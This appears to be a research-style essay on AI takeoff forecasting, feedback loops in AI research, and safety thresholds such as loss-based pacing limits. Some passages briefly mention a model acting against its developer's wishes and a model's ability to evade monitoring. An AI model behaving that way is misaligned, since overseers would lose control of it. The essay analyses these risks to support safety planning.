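Epoch AI found that the index's pace almost doubled in 2024, so 8 points a year is a reasonable figure for the older rate and 15 for the newer one. The sign gives 30 months' notice at the older rate and 16 months' notice at the newer one. A one-off jump of 10 points after the sign appears would halve both warning times.

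The table assumes a delay of four months because companies use models internally before releasing them. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic published results on 4 December for unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The August model had by then gone unreleased for more than three months.

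| Case | Notice at 8 points a year | Notice at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 30 months | 16 months |
| A 10-point jump | 15 months | 8 months |
| Steady progress, four-month delay | 26 months | 12 months |
| A 10-point jump, four-month delay | 11 months | 4 months |

The delay shortens outsiders' warning time by the full four months only if a model is dangerous while it is still inside the company, perhaps because it can act against its developer's wishes or because someone can steal it. If the danger begins with public release, the delay postpones both the warning sign and the danger, so the warning time stays the same. Criminals who need a model they can download have to wait even longer, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months.

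A 10-point jump is about twice the size of the one that came with reasoning models. A jump of 4.7 points would cut the warning time from 16 months to about 12. Feedback could shorten it by as much without any jump. If the first 5 of the 20 points take four months, and each further 5 points take 20% less time than the previous 5, all 20 take just under 12 months.

These warning times are short for governments. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, longer than any case in the table allows. Companies can act faster, as can regulators that already have the necessary powers, so it matters a great deal how much of the response is in place before the warning sign appears.

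The least certain number in the calculation is the 20 points assumed between a warning sign and a dangerous ability. Nobody knows the true distance, and Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If the distance were 10 points, progress of 15 points a year would leave only eight months of warning, even without a jump. Better evidence about the steps that lead to a dangerous ability could add more warning time than a more precise estimate of the trend.

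### How AI research could feed on itself

Researchers have built several models of the feedback loop that would shorten warning time. Tom Davidson published an early one in 2023, in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. Its central quantity is effective compute, physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of work, including designing chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.

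Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of the economy's mental work to AI that could do all of it. His middle estimate was about three years. Suppose, for example, that the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much effective computing as the less capable one. If effective computing grows tenfold every year, the transition takes four years. If growth rises to a hundredfold in the third year because AI helps, the transition takes three.

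The model is now mainly of historical interest. It treats efficiency as one multiplier that applies equally at every scale, and the later experiments on transformers suggest that this is wrong. Davidson also wrote it before reasoning models and working agents existed, so he had to guess how useful partly capable AI would be to researchers.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, later examined how far software could improve with a fixed stock of chips. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson based their answer on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest version, where research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as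 the one before.

| *r* | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1.0 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter |

A modest difference in *r* therefore determines whether progress fades or keeps accelerating until it approaches whatever limit software has. In a follow-up with Thomas Houlden, Davidson guessed that such a process had a 60% chance of squeezing more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of squeezing in more than ten.

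How suddenly the speed-up begins depends on what people still have to do. If AI instantly does 50% of a researcher's work and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The share of automated work might climb smoothly for years, yet most of the speed-up would come from automating the last few tasks. Those could be the hardest to automate, such as judging which experiment is worth running, and the speed of the people doing them would then limit research for a long time.

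### How strong is the loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure the feedback with current data. It distinguishes two events that people often confuse. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. An intelligence explosion means that capability becomes infinite in finite time. Full automation of AI research guarantees neither, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

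The test for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × extra research per point × points from efficiency

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both triple every year, so the return is 1. Extra research per point is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index. The last quantity is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which is about 6.5. If the product of these three quantities exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

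With these values, one extra point has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength would be lower.

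A loop below 1 still speeds up progress, just as the reactor that released 0.99 neutrons for every neutron still produced 100 in total. If the three quantities stayed constant, a loop of 0.56 would eventually make efficiency grow at least 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. So a doubling of the pace, such as the one METR estimates for Anthropic, doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

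The result is sensitive to the first quantity. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now estimates, and research effort still triples, the return rises to 2.1 and the loop strength to about 1.2, above the threshold. But research inputs may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI assistance.

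Even a loop above 1 could produce only a temporary burst of growth. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Reducing the cost of the cheaper process further would then save almost nothing. Some processes also have little room to improve. If chips already run at half their theoretical speed, better code can at most double their speed.

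METR has found signs of such limits. It asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents found cheap gains early, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This was in July 2026, and newer models may keep improving for longer, but the pattern supports the idea that AI makes the easy improvements first and then slows down.

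The acceleration could also be narrow, covering mathematics and code but not work that is hard to check. This would still be dangerous for computer security, where people can check results quickly.

### Algorithms that have to wait for chips

Scale-dependent improvements could slow a takeoff in a different way. An extreme example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the reason clear:

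capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training computing, A is the quality of the best algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. When A is 50 and T is 100, capability is 5,000. AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 overnight, but capability only doubles, to 10,000, because the new algorithms need more computing than the company uses. If training computing quadruples every year, the company needs about 20 months to reach a T of 1,000 and get the full benefit. The pace of building data centres, which anyone can observe, would set the pace of the takeoff.

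The wait may be much shorter in practice, since companies don't put all their computing into training their main models. By one estimate cited in the paper, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. A company in that position could raise T from 100 to 1,000 at once by stopping most of its experiments. In the example, capability would then rise from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Anthropic may have similar room to increase the computing it uses for training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer.

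The paper itself raises another objection, that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they kept scaling up and had little reason to look for others. A company with a fixed supply of chips, or an AI told to improve itself with the same constraint, would search for methods that work well in small training runs. University researchers already do this to some extent. Past scale dependence is therefore moderate evidence that a limited chip supply would slow a takeoff, but not enough to rely on.

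### Two readings of the same evidence

Forecasters who start from similar evidence disagree sharply about what will happen in 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its dates after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. This put the real world five months ahead of their scenario.

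All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecaster in the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving by about the end of 2028.

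| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research speed gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own reports of AI's help | Mid-2028 |

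The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods use figures from Anthropic or from METR's study of it, so errors in those figures would move several dates together. The February date deserves the least weight. Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%, and the other forecasters' versions had put it even lower. Keeping only the runs that reached that level treats METR's estimate as exact, despite its wide range. Allowing for that uncertainty would give a date between the old forecast and the filtered one. Lifland and colleagues also looked into why their model had missed but reached no firm conclusion.

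Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite view six weeks earlier in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He has doubts about benchmarks, and he also argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace.

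Naam's model comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which uses its own figures and finds a much smaller shortfall of about 1.8 times. If the other quantities stay the same, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that each index point makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive. Over 16 points, AI would have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. METR's later estimate, if correct, suggests a larger effect, because research has to speed up by more than overall progress does.

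If METR is right, Naam's estimate of the loop looks too low, but his conclusion could still hold, because a loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself. The models failed to reach the employee standard in Epoch AI's tests, which is further evidence for a date later than February. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that a breakthrough could change the outlook.

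The two forecasts should become easier to compare during 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher is close, the leading companies should soon have less and less reason to recruit human researchers. If they are still competing for human researchers in late 2027, and there is no sign of larger efficiency gains from the same amount of computing, that would support Naam's forecast.

### Setting thresholds in advance

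Short notice is a reason to decide beforehand what to do when AI reaches a given level of capability. Several developers have published safety frameworks that do this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks specify intolerable capabilities, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

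If steady refinement is right, a developer can set the threshold some distance before the danger and calculate that distance:

safety margin = points gained per year × years needed to prepare + allowance for a jump

With a year of preparation and an allowance of 10 points, the margin is 18 points at the older pace of 8 points a year and 25 at the newer pace of 15. Developers need to check the pace regularly, because one that set aside 8 points for a year's preparation in 2023 would have had little more than six months at the newer pace. If AI speeds up AI research, the developer should use the pace it expects during the preparation, which will be higher than the pace it last measured.

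Under the breakthrough view, thresholds have to work for methods that don't exist yet. Thresholds based on training compute are poorly suited to this, because a better method needs less compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and McCandlish suggests that many of the most capable models of 2026 may fall below it. Byrnes's imagined system, trained on one gaming card, would certainly fall below it too. Direct tests of dangerous abilities don't depend on the method, but developers would have to run them during training as well as before release, since a model built with a new method might pass several thresholds in one training run.

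Such tests are also getting harder to build. As *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out, companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities fall below some level. A test can't show that if the model gets almost everything right. One proposed remedy is to use unsolved problems, but failure to prove a new theorem is weak evidence of whether a model can help with a weapon.

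Theories of economic waves suit thresholds based on economic data instead. A government could decide now to extend unemployment benefits if office employment falls by a set amount, and then wait, because such a fall should take years. It can't handle a dangerous model this way, since employment may not change until long after the model exists.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki has proposed thresholds based on pretraining loss. Developers would agree on "common limits", set by perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass one until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's main monitoring technique, in which a second system reads a model's written reasoning. As Davidmanheim quotes him, he expects further transformative abilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, but doesn't know what they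 will be.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on that text, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The time from 0.76 to the range Pachocki names depends on which of OpenAI's past rates one uses.

| Yearly fall in loss | Basis | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
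| 0.156 | The pace since February 2026, as Cotra and Denain fitted it | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.06 | The average since early 2024 | 12 months | 16 months |
| 0.022 | The pace before February 2026 | 33 months | 44 months |

At the fastest of these rates, companies would have about half a year to agree on a first limit. That is very little time to choose a test text, find someone to enforce the limit and define the milestone.

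Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. This objection is convincing, and it shows how a limit based on one method can fail when a new method arrives.

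Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter "Z". It gives zero probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with an unusual tokenizer or a different training objective that the company could defend on other grounds.

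The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. How much a cap achieved would depend largely on the size of this shift. Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. In the warning-time example, slowing progress from 15 points a year to 52% of that rate would extend the notice from 16 months to 31. But Ivanov's models come from a period without a cap, and companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

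They add that a cap could create a jump. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that companies couldn't use, and a company could apply them all at once if the limit rose or it broke the agreement. gw suspects something similar happened by accident at OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a delay can be worthwhile even if some of the progress arrives later in a burst, but they would prefer that it also restrict research on pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers direct caps on computing or a compulsory delay before companies use new models.

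Raising a limit in small steps would make a burst less likely, because companies could use only a little of the stored progress at a time. Kaplan would also track each model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking overall ability would have caught o3. Tracking the research speedup matters most if research feeds back on itself, because AI could keep accelerating research inside a company even if all its published models stayed under the limit.
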